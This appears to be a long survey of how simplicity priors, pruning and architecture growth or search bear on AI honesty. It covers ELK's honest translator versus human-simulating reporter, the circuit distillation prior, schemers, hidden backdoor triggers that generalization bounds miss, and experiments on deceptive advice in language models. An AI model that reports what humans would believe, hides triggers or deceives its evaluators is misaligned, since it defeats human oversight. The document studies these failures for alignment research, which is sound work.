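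Developers can train the reporter only on situations that people understand well enough to label. Two kinds of reporter would answer correctly in all of them. One, the direct translator, reads what the predictor represents as true and puts it into human terms. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe. Their answers differ only when something happens that people would not notice, and in those cases only the direct translator is honest.

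Even when the labels are correct, the inductive bias decides between the two reporters. If people make mistakes in labelling, the loss itself can favour the simulator. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an agent can learn to predict an evaluator's mistakes, every agent that performs as well as possible under all conditions is dishonest. Selecting architectures by training loss would then make the problem worse, because the networks that fit the labels best would be those that reproduce the mistakes.

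A penalty on complexity favours the simulator over the translator if the predictor is large enough. The simulator needs a complete model of how people think, but the complexity of that model depends on people and doesn't increase as the predictor grows. The translator needs only a way to find each human concept in the predictor, but this can become more complex as the predictor grows, with no obvious limit. For example, if the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, a translator that counts the people in a room has to define "person" in those terms.

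The translator could be less complex if it reused the predictor's model of people and their language. In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), Hubinger finds this quite plausible but describes two cases in which it fails. The predictor might model people as collections of neurons, which would make it hard to extract the meanings of words. Or it might contain a usable account of how people turn facts into words, but one that includes their mistakes. Copying that account would be the simplest option, and the translator would then repeat the mistakes. The simulator doesn't need to interpret a question, because it can pass the words to the model of a person and output the reply.

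### Letting the translator reuse the model's work

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computation. They imagine that the predictor and a human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which the value of one affects the probabilities of others. Inference means working out the likely values of all the variables from the few that can be observed. The simulator has to do this in the human's Bayes net to answer even one question, whereas the translator only has to look up the result of inference that the predictor has already done in its own.

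Looking up the result can also take a lot of computation. If the predictor has 10^13 variables, the translator might have to read a large number of them to answer almost any question. If perfect inference in the human's net took a fixed amount of work, the penalty would again favour the simulator once the predictor was large enough. But no one can solve many problems perfectly, such as reading an encrypted message without the key. The simulator's inference is therefore imperfect, and improving it takes more computation. The translator can use everything the predictor has already worked out, and this advantage may grow as the predictor improves.

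The advantage matters only if the training questions are hard enough. If the simulator can answer all of them with moderate computation, it doesn't need better inference. The encrypted message wouldn't help either, because both reporters would fail on it. The translator must also be a more efficient way to save computation than any other change to the simulator. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a cleverly designed set of questions could meet these conditions.

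In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger is more sceptical. Under a strong enough penalty on time or depth, the best reporter is a table of memorised answers, so the penalty has to include some preference for simplicity. But that preference again counts against the translator, whose complexity could outweigh the time it saves. Circuit size already includes a preference for simplicity, because the number of gates is also a kind of description length. Hubinger knows of no particular reason why circuit size should or shouldn't strike the right balance.

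Penalties on computation can also favour shortcuts. Hubinger imagines a network that predicts the movements of balls in a box, trained on examples in which each ball collides only with its neighbours. The simplest rule covers collisions between any two balls, but the fastest checks only neighbours and fails as soon as the balls mix. By the same logic, a penalty on computation could favour a reporter that leaves out any check that never changed an answer in training, such as whether someone has tampered with the camera.

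Other proposals try to limit which parts of the predictor a reporter can use. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* grouped the main ideas from the 197 entries to a contest in early 2022 and gave a counterexample to each. Several entrants wanted to penalise reporters for relying on too many of the predictor's internal values, which is much like pruning the connections between the two. They hoped the translator would need only a few values. But establishing what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer values than establishing what is true. Christiano and colleagues describe a thief who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to think the diamond is safe, whether or not it is later stolen. A reporter penalised for using more values can therefore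 use only those that show the camera has been rigged, and answer that the diamond is safe.

Another proposal is to compress the predictor's state to just enough to answer questions, in the hope of discarding whatever a simulator needs. But in principle, the most compact record might be a description of what a person would believe. The Alignment Research Center thinks this description may take too much computation to produce in practice, and expects the best compression to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

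### The circuit distillation prior

The direct translator relies on how one particular predictor represents the world, so its answers would become nonsense if that representation changed. The human simulator would work with almost any predictor that supplies a video. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalising reporters that work with many predictors. A dishonest reporter could avoid this penalty by memorising some feature of its own predictor, such as its size, and giving nonsense answers whenever that feature was absent. The circuit distillation prior was proposed in March 2022 to prevent this.

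Call the predictor M and the reporter f, and write f+ for the direct translator and f− for the human simulator. Both must answer all the training questions correctly and pass checks that their answers are consistent with one another. H is the part of M that models people, and M−H is the rest of M. The cost c of any of these is the number of gates it needs, so c(M) = c(H) + c(M−H). If only the reporter's size counts, the translator wins when

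c(f+) < c(f−).

The circuit distillation prior adds a second cost, which is lower the more the reporter reveals about M. To calculate it, one looks for the smallest predictor, M′, with which the reporter would still answer the training questions correctly. The total cost is approximately

c(f) + c(M) − c(M′).

The translator does no inference of its own, so every answer must already be present in the predictor, in the form in which M has it. The proposal therefore takes M′ to be the whole of M, and the translator's total cost is c(f+). The simulator needs nothing from M except the model of a person. Its M′ is H, and its total cost is c(f−) + c(M) − c(H). The translator now wins when

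c(f+) < c(f−) + c(M−H).

Suppose M has 1,000 million gates, of which 200 million model people and 800 million do everything else. The simulator takes 400 million gates and the translator 1,100 million, so size alone favours the simulator. The second penalty raises the simulator's total to 1,200 million and leaves the translator's unchanged, so the translator is favoured. If the translator needed 1,300 million gates, the simulator would still be favoured. The second penalty makes it easier for the translator to be favoured but doesn't guarantee it, especially if M is small compared with the translator.

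Memorising M no longer helps the simulator. It could compare the other 800 million gates of M with a stored list and stop working if they differed. Its M′ would then be the whole of M, but the comparison would add at least 800 million gates to the reporter, so its total would still be at least 1,200 million. A more efficient test might identify M from a small part of its behaviour. If such a test took 100 million gates, the total would fall to 500 million and the penalty would easily favour the simulator. The proposal gives reasons to think such a test would be hard to construct, but cannot rule one out.

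The assumption that the translator needs the whole of M also seems generous. If all the training questions are about the diamond, the translator can probably do without the parts of M that forecast the weather. If 600 million gates were enough, its total would be 1,500 million, and the penalty would favour the simulator. For the penalty to favour the translator, the training questions would have to cover most of what the predictor represents.

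The proposal doesn't specify an implementation, but pruning could provide a rough one. Researchers could freeze a reporter, prune the predictor for as long as the reporter's training answers stayed correct, and count the remaining weights. A high count would be a point in the reporter's favour. Pruning the predictor and reporter together would instead favour a small reporter, without measuring how much of the predictor it uses.

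### Where pruning differs from minimising a circuit

None of these arguments applies directly to a pruned network. They concern the smallest of all possible circuits for a task, while pruning starts from one trained network and removes whatever it can without raising the loss much. Even if Christiano's conjecture were true, pruning a schemer might never produce the honest circuit, because the trained network might not contain it.

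Pruning also counts weights rather than gates, so a weight stored with many digits counts the same as one with few, even though it takes more gates to multiply. Carlsmith's estimate concerns steps in sequence, and his imaginary network could lose 90% of its weights and still have all 1,000 layers. A penalty on depth would restrict sequential reasoning more directly.

Language models can also do more steps of computation by writing out their reasoning before they answer. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects honesty by giving models dilemmas in which telling the truth means losing something. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's work, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise. When the models had to answer immediately, they favoured the honest option about 80% of the time. They became more honest when they reasoned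 first, and generally more so the longer they reasoned.

The content of the reasoning explains only part of this. Given the reasoning without its conclusion, another model correctly predicted nearly all the cases that ended in honest advice, but did no better than chance on those that ended in deceptive advice. Rewording the question or adding noise to a model's internal values also reversed deceptive answers more often than honest ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that deceptive answers are less stable, so almost any further processing tends to change them.

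The experiment measures what models recommend, not whether they report what they represent as true. It also varies the length of the reasoning, not the size of the network. But it suggests that limiting computation when a model answers could make it less honest, whereas Ren and colleagues found more lying in models trained with more computation.

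## What mathematical results on simplicity guarantee

The arguments about schemers and translators are attempts to predict which network training would select, and none of them is a guarantee. The Occam bound, a result from learning theory, does give a guarantee for simple models, but it covers their accuracy on new data, not their honesty.

### The Occam bound

Suppose researchers fix a code for writing down models before they look at any data. They then draw n training examples independently from some source and train a model that takes L bits to write down. With probability at least 1 − δ,

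error on new data ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Both errors measure the fraction of answers that are wrong, the new data come from the same source as the training data, and δ is the accepted risk that the training set is misleading. Wilson (2025) gives a general form of this bound in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* and argues that it helps explain why very large networks generalize.

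The proof starts with a single model chosen in advance. The chance that its training error is below its true error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). But training chooses a model after seeing the data, and among many candidates a few will fit by luck. The proof therefore divides the risk δ among all possible models and gives each model of L bits a share of δ · 2^−L. These shares add up to at most δ, as long as no model's description is the beginning of another's. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ · 2^−L and solving for t gives the square root. Models with short descriptions get a better guarantee because there are few of them, which makes a lucky fit unlikely.

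For a model of 10,000 bits, a million examples and δ = 0.01, L ln 2 is about 6,931 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6. Dividing their sum by two million gives 0.00347, and the square root of that is about 0.059. So, with 99% probability, the model's error on new data is at most 5.9 percentage points above its training error. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper version for models that make no training errors, which removes the square root and the factor of 2 and lowers the limit to about 0.7%. A memorised table of a million yes-or-no answers needs about a million bits, which raises the square root to 0.59. Even with no training errors, the limit on the table's error is then 59%, higher than the 50% expected from guessing.

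Yang and colleagues point out that making a class of models a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to the description of each model. Searching through a million architectures would therefore barely change the bound.

Anyone can calculate the bound for a finished network from its training error and compressed file size, whatever algorithm trained it. According to Wilson, researchers have obtained informative bounds of this kind for models with billions of parameters. But the bound can be very loose. De Lambilly and Duffner's digit classifier had about 6,200 weights, or about 49,600 bits at 8 bits per weight, ignoring the bits needed to record which weights remain. With the 60,000 training images in MNIST, the bound allows test error to exceed training error by 54 percentage points, whereas the network's actual test error was 0.56%.

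### Rare inputs and hidden triggers

The bound limits the average error rate on inputs from the same source as the training data. A trigger that appears in one input in ten million can add at most one error per ten million answers, far fewer than the 59,000 errors per million that the bound in the worked example allows. A training set of a million examples would also have about a 90% chance of not containing the trigger. If the source never produces the trigger, a network could have an error rate of zero on that source and still do anything when shown the trigger.

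The bits that encode a trigger also barely change the bound. In the example, an extra 100 bits would raise it from 0.0589 to 0.0592. Because the bound counts errors against the labels, a human simulator that reproduces the labellers' mistakes gets the same guarantee as an honest reporter of the same length.

Choosing the shortest model that fits the data would remove a trigger added to an otherwise complete mechanism. But the shortest model may itself be a shortcut. Yang and colleagues give the example of recognising strings in which a block of zeros precedes an equally long block of ones. If the training strings have at most four digits, only 01 and 0011 fit the rule. Listing those two can take fewer bits than describing the general rule, but the list wrongly rejects every longer string that fits it.

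Yang and colleagues trained two versions of a small transformer to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions step by step. One had access to all the previous working, and the other only to the subproblem it was solving. Both got at least 99.6% of answers right when the working was no longer than the maximum in training. When it was 1.5 to 2 times that length, the restricted version still got 99.6% right, but the unrestricted one got 14.2%. They also prove that a rule that reads everything must fail on some familiar subproblem once the surrounding text changes, if it is shorter than any rule that reads only the relevant part.

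A suitable architecture can therefore block a shortcut that a preference for short descriptions would select. But comparing the two versions by accuracy under training conditions would have given almost no reason to choose the restricted one. Yang and colleagues could design the restricted version because they already knew which text was irrelevant.

### What networks with random weights compute

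The Occam bound applies to short models but doesn't show that training finds them. Some evidence that training does comes from networks with random weights. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* studied a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs. These have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions. It estimated that, with random weights, the most likely function was about 10^39 times as likely as the least likely. Likelier functions also tended to have shorter Boolean expressions.

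Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* why the strength of this bias matters. The number of functions that take K bits to describe grows roughly as 2^K, so a method with no preference would almost always pick a complex one. In a typical network, the probability of drawing any particular function falls roughly as 2^−K, and the two effects cancel. A given 30-bit function is about a thousand times less likely than a given 20-bit one, but there are about a thousand times as many 30-bit functions. The two groups are therefore about equally likely at the start, and the data determine which is favoured. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.8K), 120-bit functions would together be about a million times as likely as 20-bit ones.

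Mingard and colleagues tested this with a type of network whose simplicity bias weakens when its initial weights are more spread out. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 input combinations until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. Networks with the weaker bias did much worse when the target function was simple, and all the networks did badly when it was very complex. Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the huge number of complex functions.

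*Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (Fink, 2026) derives the bias towards simple functions exactly for an idealised network of logic gates. Each layer has k gates, every gate reads the whole layer below, and each gate's rule is random. As the number of layers grows, the probability of a function containing I bits of information approaches 2^−I. Beyond a critical depth, which is proportional to 2^k, the functions "always true" and "always false" account for almost all of the probability. With two inputs there are 16 possible functions, and a single random gate produces each with a probability of 6.25%. With four layers, "always true" and "always false" each have a probability of about 31%, according to the companion paper *Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine* (2026).

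The strength of the bias can vary between neural networks. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, trace it largely to the operation that each unit applies, which is usually max(0, x). They searched for the operation that generalized best on each dataset. For classifying images, the new operations were hardly better than the usual one. For predicting numerical values and for many tabular datasets, the new operations did better by making the network compute more complex functions. With a new operation, a network learning modular addition, which is arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, converged about ten times faster.

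Another of their tests used images that each paired a handwritten digit with a photograph. In training, either one was enough to predict the label. A standard network relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. A different operation made the network rely more on the photograph, but with long enough training it went back to relying mainly on simple features.

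Architecture selection can therefore weaken the simplicity bias as well as strengthen it. Teney and colleagues selected operations by their performance on held-out data, and the selected operations favoured complexity wherever that improved performance. Adding layers strengthens the bias in Fink's logic gates, up to the critical depth, but weakened it in some of Mingard and colleagues' networks.

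### Trading accuracy for simplicity

Random weights show what a network favours before it sees any data. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes how that preference competes with the fit to the data. It mostly concerns an ideal Bayesian learner, which gives every weight setting some initial probability and shifts that probability towards the settings that fit best. After n examples, the learner prefers whichever solution has the lowest value of approximately

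n · ℓ + λ · ln n.

Here ℓ is the solution's average loss per example. The learning coefficient λ reflects how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low. If every weight matters, λ is half the number of weights. If some can vary freely, λ is smaller, so twice λ is effectively the number of parameters the solution uses. In the toy example from the first section, the straight line fixes one quantity and the bent line fixes three. Their coefficients are 1/2 and 3/2 if the data include inputs above 2, where the bend shows.

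The loss term grows in proportion to n, but the complexity term grows only with the logarithm of n. The learner can therefore favour a simple solution when n is small, even if that solution fits less well. If the complex solution has a λ that is higher by 100 and a loss that is lower by 0.01 per example, the learner favours the simple solution up to about 117,000 examples and the complex one after that.

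Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that this could favour misaligned systems. Human values involve many special cases, so a rough rule that complies with them on most training inputs may need far fewer effective parameters than real compliance. A Bayesian learner could then prefer the rough rule even if the aligned behaviour is the single best solution on the training data. Hubinger's schemer needed to match the honest model's loss, but the rough rule can be preferred despite a higher loss. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that pruning a finished model may worsen the problem, because it usually gives up some accuracy to reduce complexity.

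More data should eventually correct the preference, but the more rarely the rough rule fails, the more data this takes. If it failed on one example in a million, adding 5 to the loss each time, the same difference of 100 in λ would keep it preferred until about 400 million examples. If it never failed on the training data, no amount of similar data would help. More similar data also wouldn't help against a hidden trigger that never appears in the data. The learning coefficient doesn't reflect the inactive part either. For example, both toy networks have a λ of 1/2 when the only inputs are 0, 1 and 2.

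The argument by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues is a proof of concept, and gradient descent need not choose the solution an ideal Bayesian learner would. They cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which gradient descent did follow the predicted order. Transformers learning a regression task first approached a solution with a low estimated λ, then settled on one with a higher λ. But in that experiment the simpler solution generalised, while the more complex one memorised the training data. Whether simplicity is harmful depends on which solution is simpler, and the experiment did not involve human values.

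### Simple functions and simple mechanisms

Most results on random networks concern the simplicity of the function a network computes. Mingard and colleagues, for example, measured how far they could compress the function's list of outputs. The mechanism, which is the computation inside the network that produces those outputs, can be complicated even if the function is simple.

Fink's machines illustrate the difference. The probability of a function depends only on how many entries in its output table are true. "Copy a" and "exactly one of a and b is true" are each true in two of the four cases, so they are equally likely, although copying an input requires no logic. Of the 4,096 ways to fill in a two-layer machine with two inputs, 168 compute "copy a". One passes a upwards. Another produces the same output less directly, by computing "a or b" and then checking that both this and a are true.

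The learning coefficient λ is defined at a particular weight setting, so it can differ between some mechanisms that compute the same function. If the toy network's extra unit is active but its outgoing weight is zero, the network still produces the straight line. However, that weight has to stay near zero, and this extra requirement raises λ from 1/2 to 1. A unit that is inactive on all the data adds nothing to λ.

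Whether a false report is dishonest depends on the mechanism that produces it. Suppose a network in the warehouse reports that the door is shut whatever its sensors detect. Its output is a constant function, the kind that Fink's deep machines favour most. The network might ignore its sensors, or it might represent an open door correctly but override that when it reports. In the second case, pruning could remove the door detector without changing any report, and the network would be just as wrong but no longer dishonest. If the network also used the detector for another task, such as deciding when to turn on the heating, pruning would probably keep it, and the reports would still be dishonest.

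## Experiments that grow or search for architectures by their loss

Architecture selection can simplify a network only if its criterion favours simpler networks. A short derivation shows that the training loss alone does not favour smaller networks. The kind of network a growing or searching procedure favours therefore depends on what else its designers build into it.

### Why training loss never prefers the smaller network

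Take a small network with weights w and add some units, with incoming weights u and outgoing weights v. If all the outgoing weights are zero, the new units don't affect the output, and the larger network computes exactly what the small one does. The small network's best setting is therefore also available to the larger one:

lowest loss over all (w, u, v) ≤ lowest loss with v = 0 = lowest loss over w.

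The larger network's lowest possible loss is never higher than the smaller network's. Adding a layer also cannot raise the lowest possible loss, as long as some setting of the layer's weights passes its input on unchanged.

The straight and bent networks from the first section illustrate this. Suppose the correct answer always equals the input. The training inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, but a measurement error has changed the last answer to 3.2. The best straight line has a slope of about 1.043 and a total squared error of 0.0143. The bent network fits all four answers exactly by adding 0.2 times its extra unit, so the training loss favours it. But for input 4 it outputs 4.4, while the straight line outputs about 4.17, which is closer to the correct answer of 4.

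A penalty on size can reverse the choice. If each connection adds a penalty of α, the extra unit's two connections add 2α, and selection favours the straight line once α exceeds about 0.007. Selecting by loss on held-out data can also reverse it, for example if that data includes input 4. So can a limit on training time, because the inequality compares the lowest possible losses, which gradient descent may not reach in a given number of steps.

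These three pressures favour different things. A size penalty discourages every part that doesn't lower the loss, including an inactive hidden trigger. Selection on held-out data discourages only parts that worsen results on those data, so it wouldn't expose a trigger that never appears in them. A time limit favours architectures that learn quickly, which need not be small.

### Deciding where a network should grow

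Cascade-correlation, which Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere introduced in 1990, is an early method for growing networks. It starts with no units between the inputs and the outputs and trains until the error stops falling. It then trains a candidate unit so that its output correlates as strongly as possible with the remaining error, inserts that unit, freezes its incoming weights and retrains the output weights. Each new unit also receives the outputs of all the earlier ones, so the network gets deeper as it grows.

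De Lambilly and Duffner describe several later methods that use gradients to decide where to grow a network. Splitting Steepest Descent replaces an existing unit with two and calculates which split would improve the network most. Its extension, Firefly, can also add new units and whole layers. At each stage, it searches larger networks that behave almost like the current one and greedily selects the best additions.

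Another approach measures "expressivity bottlenecks". For each training example, it calculates the change in a layer's output that would best reduce the loss on that example. Gradient descent can't make all these changes at once, because the layer uses the same weights for every example. Two examples might give the layer almost identical inputs but require opposite changes in its output. The bottleneck is the average gap between the best changes and those the layer can make, and the method adds units that narrow it.

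All these methods look for the place where new units would best reduce the training loss. Fitting a mislabelled example may also require a change that the existing layer can't make, so a growing method could add units just to memorise it. Most of the methods grow the network on a schedule fixed in advance. AutoGrow instead stops growing a block of layers once an addition fails to improve performance, but even this rule doesn't specify how much accuracy an extra unit should add to justify enlarging the network.

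### Networks that grow and shrink

De Lambilly and Duffner's network, which is penalised for every open gate, combines pruning with growth. It grows when pruning has nearly stalled, meaning that the number of open gates is less than 5% below its recent average. It adds units to every layer and a new layer to every block, and pruning then removes what isn't needed. After 12 rounds of growth, a final phase increases the penalty for each open gate fiftyfold.

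De Lambilly and Duffner compared this with pruning alone, starting both from the same architectures. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are standard sets of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

| Dataset | Procedure | Weights kept | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | pruning only | 5,762 | 98.75% |
| MNIST | growing and pruning | 6,234 | 99.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | pruning only | 696,837 | 91.62% |
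| CIFAR-10 | growing and pruning | 157,765 | 92.22% |
| CIFAR-100 | pruning only | 410,827 | 64.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | growing and pruning | 179,857 | 66.56% |

On both sets of photographs, the networks that had grown ended up smaller and more accurate. This surprised de Lambilly and Duffner, who suggest that the added weights help training find more efficient solutions. In one run on CIFAR-10, the procedure eventually removed at least 500,000 weights whose gates, before the first round of growth, had been almost certain to stay open. The new units may have made these older weights redundant, but training removed them because of the penalty on gates.

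However, a network doesn't have to be grown to be small. On CIFAR-10, a pruning method called ART reduced an existing human-designed network to 37,203 weights, about a quarter as many as the grown network kept, with slightly higher accuracy (92.69%). De Lambilly and Duffner note that some competing methods used the test set to some extent during training, whereas theirs did not.

In *Biologically-Inspired Homeostasis for Neuroevolution*, Singh, Lyu and Desell studied growth and pruning in an evolutionary search, which creates new networks by mutating and recombining earlier ones and keeps those with the lowest error. Such searches tend to produce bloated networks because they accept large increases in size for tiny gains in accuracy. They alternated between phases in which mutations could enlarge a network but not shrink it and phases in which they could shrink it but not enlarge it. Both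 kinds of phase also allowed neutral operations such as copying. They tested nine schedules on two forecasting tasks, predicting an aircraft's pitch and a wind turbine's power output. Each run created 10,000 networks, and they repeated every setting ten times.

None of the schedules changed the error significantly. The schedule with 50 networks per growth phase and 200 per shrinking phase reduced the average size from 75.7 to 67.9 weights on the aircraft data (p = 0.0040) and from 103.1 to 79.0 on the turbine data (p = 0.0019). Singh and colleagues didn't correct for testing nine schedules, but both p-values are below the threshold of about 0.0056 that a strict correction within each dataset would set. Schedules with shorter shrinking phases had less consistent effects, and some produced larger networks on average on the aircraft data.

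In this experiment, the search still selected networks by their error. The networks became smaller because the search generated more small candidates, and some of these were accurate enough to be selected. A procedure can therefore produce smaller networks even if it doesn't select by size.

### What late additions do inside a network

A growing procedure also needs a fair way to compare new units with older ones. Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity*, compared growing with pruning in networks that ended with the same share of active units. The growing networks started with 5% of the units in their editable layers active and turned on more in stages, while the pruned networks started with all of them active.

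Growing and pruning did about equally well on simple image tasks. On CIFAR-100, with half of the editable units active at the end, a grown convolutional network reached 54.3% accuracy, a pruned one 50.2% and an unedited one 49.7%. (The abstract nevertheless describes growth as weaker during editing.) When Lillo and Cheney reset the grown and pruned networks and retrained them with their final architectures fixed, the difference disappeared, so it had come from how the networks were trained and not from their architectures.

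Soon after insertion, new units were about as active as older ones but received much weaker gradients, so gradient descent did relatively little to improve them. Growing the network more often within a fixed training budget made the problem worse. This helps explain why timing matters, since a procedure that prunes soon after growing may discard units that would have become useful with more training.

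Lillo and Cheney also edited a residual network, in which shortcuts carry information past groups of layers. When they edited every stage and left half of the editable channels active, growing gave 58.5% accuracy and pruning 58.0%. The last stage describes each image by 64 numbers. These varied more from image to image in the grown networks than in the pruned ones, but along fewer independent directions (an effective rank of 0.405 against 0.528, on a scale up to 1). A linear classifier that read only these numbers identified the class 45.4% of the time in the grown networks and 50.5% in the pruned ones.

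Two procedures can therefore produce networks of the same size and nearly the same accuracy that organise information differently internally. The grown networks' representations were simpler in that they used fewer directions, but it was harder to read the image's class from them. This difference would matter to researchers who want to compare a network's reports with what it represents, but selecting networks by accuracy would not detect it.

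### Training speed as a code length

Some researchers have tried to get a preference for simplicity from the losses themselves, by looking at how quickly they fall. Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, start from the marginal likelihood. This is the probability that an architecture gives to the correct training answers when one averages over random settings of its weights. If each setting gives definite answers, it is simply the share of weight settings that fit all the data. For training examples D₁ to Dₙ, the rules of probability give

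log P(D) = log P(D₁) + log P(D₂ | D₁) + … + log P(Dₙ | D₁, …, Dₙ₋₁).

Each term in the log marginal likelihood measures how well the model predicts the next answer after learning from all the earlier ones. With the sign reversed, each term is a loss, and the losses add up to the area under a learning curve. A model that learns to predict well from few examples has a small area and therefore a high marginal likelihood.

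The total is also a code length. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the inputs and the same untrained model, but only the sender has the answers. The sender encodes the first answer using the model's prediction, both train their copies on that answer, and they repeat this for each remaining answer. The better the model predicts an answer, the fewer bits are needed to send it. The sender never has to transmit the weights, because the receiver can reproduce them. This method, called prequential coding, is a way to apply the minimum description length principle without encoding the network itself.

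A memorised table does badly by this standard. It can't predict an answer it hasn't stored yet, so each new yes-or-no answer adds a full bit of loss. Unnecessarily flexible models also do worse, because they need more examples to rule out wrong patterns. Lyle and colleagues tested this with linear models that could use up to 30 features, of which only the first 15 carried information about the answer. The marginal likelihood and their estimates of it were all highest for the model with exactly those 15. Selecting for the lowest training loss could never favour 15 features over 30, because the larger model can match the smaller one by giving the extra features weights of zero.

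Pruning can approximate this kind of selection. Lyle and colleagues prove that when a linear combination of models learns to predict the data, it gives the largest weight to the model that scores best on one of their estimates, provided the models' errors are independent and certain other conditions hold. Removing the models with the smallest weights then keeps those that predicted new examples best. They found a similar pattern among the units in the last hidden layer of small image networks, but call this evidence preliminary. The exact results hold only for linear models and infinitely wide networks.

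Their analysis assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data. A shortcut that works throughout training can therefore have a high marginal likelihood. In the warehouse example, an architecture that quickly learns to use brightness will predict well after fewer examples than one that has to learn what a door looks like, so selecting by code length would favour it.

Interpreting the summed loss as a code length also requires the model to predict each answer before training on it. Ordinary training makes many passes, or epochs, through the same data. From the second epoch on, the receiver would already have every answer, so nothing would be left to send, and a memorised table could have a loss of zero. Summing the loss over many epochs therefore mostly measures how quickly a network fits its training data, and only the loss in the first epoch measures how well it predicts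 unseen answers.

Ru, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *Speedy Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search*, nevertheless found such sums useful. They summed training losses early in training and checked how well the sums ranked thousands of image architectures by their eventual test accuracy. The sums did better than either validation accuracy measured equally early or sums of validation losses. But the best version used only the losses from the most recent epoch, which is close to using the current training loss. Ru and colleagues warn that networks can eventually overfit and reach a loss near zero, after which the losses no longer separate good architectures from bad ones. They still regard validation accuracy after full training as the gold standard.

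In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues raised a more basic objection, which applies even when a model sees each example only once. The marginal likelihood measures how probable the data were before any training, but people usually want to know how well the trained model predicts new data. Suppose one model needs 1 bit for each of the first 100 answers and 0.1 bits for each of the next 900, a total of 190 bits. Another needs 1 bit for each of the first 500 and 0.05 bits for each of the next 500, a total of 525 bits. The marginal likelihood strongly favours the first model, even though the second now predicts new answers better.

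Lotfi and colleagues suggest leaving out the early terms. Without the first 500 answers, the totals are 50 and 25 bits, and the second model scores better. But the early terms contain most of the penalty for complexity, so leaving them out makes the criterion more like an ordinary test on held-out data.

### Searches that reward fast learning

Architecture search methods favoured networks that learn quickly before anyone justified this preference in terms of code length. Training every candidate fully takes a lot of compute, so many methods compare networks that are still far from fully trained. Shu, Wang and Cai (2019), in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-Based Neural Architecture Search*, examined the results of five such methods. Each method searched for a cell, a small module that researchers stack many times to build a network. The winning cells were close to the widest and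 shallowest available, with most of their internal steps connected directly to the cell's inputs.

Shu and colleagues compared these cells with versions that had the same operations but random connections. The wide, shallow cells learned faster and more steadily, because their gradients were less noisy and their loss changed more smoothly with the weights. After full training, however, the winning cells from four of the five methods (all but AmoebaNet) were less accurate than some of their random versions.

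They then rewired all five cells to be as wide and shallow as possible, with almost the same number of weights. Test error fell for all five on CIFAR-100, but rose for four on CIFAR-10 and for all five on a harder set of photographs. For example, the error of the cell from a method called ENAS went from 16.67% to 16.04% on CIFAR-100 and from 30.68% to 31.36% on the harder set.

The search therefore favoured shallow cells, although its objective did not include depth. A shallow cell is simpler in that it takes fewer sequential steps, and Carlsmith expects a schemer to need more of these. But the bias came from a short training budget, and the shallow cells did not have fewer weights. The effect on whole networks was also limited, because they still contained 20 cells in a row.

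Differentiable search, by contrast, can favour operations that have no weights. DARTS, the best-known differentiable method, places several possible operations on each connection and mixes them in adjustable proportions. It trains the network's weights on one part of the data, adjusts the proportions to reduce the loss on another part, and then keeps the operations with the largest proportions. From 2019 on, several groups reported that long searches often fill the cells with these weightless operations, especially skip connections, which copy their input. A skip connection works immediately and helps gradients reach earlier layers, whereas a convolution has to be trained before it becomes useful. The resulting networks have fewer weights but often perform poorly after full training. Later methods stop the search earlier or limit the number of skip connections.

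Here selection by loss produces networks that are simpler by one measure but generalize worse. Using held-out loss didn't prevent this, because DARTS measured it while all the operations were still being trained together. Such a search gives little evidence about which finished mechanism is best.

More recent systems reduce the problem by training the finalists fully. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) have a language model propose complete networks, including image, signal and text classifiers. The system trains each candidate for 30% of its planned epochs, up to a limit of one hour, and the language model uses the results to propose more. Once the language model has found a good design, it divides it into replaceable modules, and a conventional evolutionary search tries different combinations. In both stages, the system fully trains the eight best candidates,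 then chooses one by its score on validation data.

This produced the best result on 11 of 17 tasks. The language model found strong designs quickly but soon stopped improving, and the evolutionary search often improved on them further. On one image task it reduced the error from 45.08% to 38.71%. An architecture that learns slowly can still lose in the first round, but one that learns quickly and ends up worse is less likely to win overall. The standard procedure limits memory but doesn't penalise size within that limit.

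### Coding agents that edit the architecture

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program that lets a coding agent improve a language model's training script without supervision. The agent repeatedly changes the script, trains a model for five minutes and measures the loss on held-out text in bits per byte. It keeps each change if the loss has fallen and undoes it otherwise. The agent can change anything in the script, including the architecture, but not the data or the evaluation.

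Bits per byte is |D:H|, the code length of the held-out text given the model, divided by the length of that text. It leaves out |H|, the length of the model's own description. In a run that Garry's List reported, the agent kept 15 changes from 83 experiments. One increased the number of layers from the default eight to nine. Others limited how much preceding text some layers could use, which reduces computation. Another halved the amount of text processed per training step, which allowed more steps within the five-minute limit. With such a short limit, a change that speeds up training can be kept even if it would make no difference to a model trained for weeks.

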